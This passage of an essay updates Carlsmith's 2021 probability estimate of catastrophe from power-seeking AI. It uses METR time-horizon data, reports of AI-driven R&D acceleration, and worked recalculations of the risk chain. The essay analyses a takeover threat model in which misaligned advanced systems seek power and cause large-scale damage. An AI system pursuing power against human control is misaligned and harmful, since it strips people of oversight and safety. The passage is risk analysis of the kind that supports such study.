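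METR's results support the premise too, with more qualifications. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on their largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's method and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

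AI is also weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated horizons for tasks that models complete 80% of the time were 33 and 41 times longer than the real ones. Neither METR's horizons nor the hacking test measures whether a system understands what it could gain from power.

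The first premise isn't settled, but Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, and 65% now looks much too low. His doubt about the second premise was that specialised tools that don't plan might do the work just as well. Companies are building planning agents anyway, and benefiting from them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. Readers can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, the incentives seem unlikely to disappear. Giving both premises 95% produces a total of 8.9%, so treating them as certain would make little difference.

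The more important question is whether Carlsmith's other four probabilities should change. He estimated them assuming that the first two premises would come true sometime before 2070, and the evidence now indicates that they may come true early and fast. Tom Davidson reasons similarly about a different chain in *Updates from METR report* (2026). For AI to speed up its own development, better models must do more research work, that work must add to total research effort even if computing power is scarce, and the extra effort must produce better models. METR's assessment of Anthropic made Davidson much more confident in the first step but only slightly more confident in the second, because a shortage of computing power could still slow things down later.

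A similar revision could raise Carlsmith's 40% for alignment being much harder, because faster progress leaves researchers less time and gives companies more reason to cut corners. As an invented example, suppose he had given it 60% if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow, with a one-in-three chance of fast progress, which averages to 40%. If the chance of fast progress is now 80%, the average rises to 54% and his total rises from 9.9% to 13.3%.

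Other evidence could lower the estimate for a later stage. Carlsmith's main reason for doubting that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage was that smaller incidents would come first and people would react. Public alarm in 2026 came while the damage was still small. If that lowers his estimate for this stage from 65% to 45%, his total falls from 9.9% to 6.8%. With both changes, the total is 9.2%, close to the original, even though two of the four estimates have changed substantially.

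An early arrival also lengthens the period the estimate covers. APS systems that first appear in 2060 would have ten years to cause a catastrophe before Carlsmith's deadline, while systems that first appear in 2027 would have 43. The yearly risk might fall as people learn to control such systems, or rise as the systems improve, and it isn't possible to tell which from Carlsmith's 2021 numbers.
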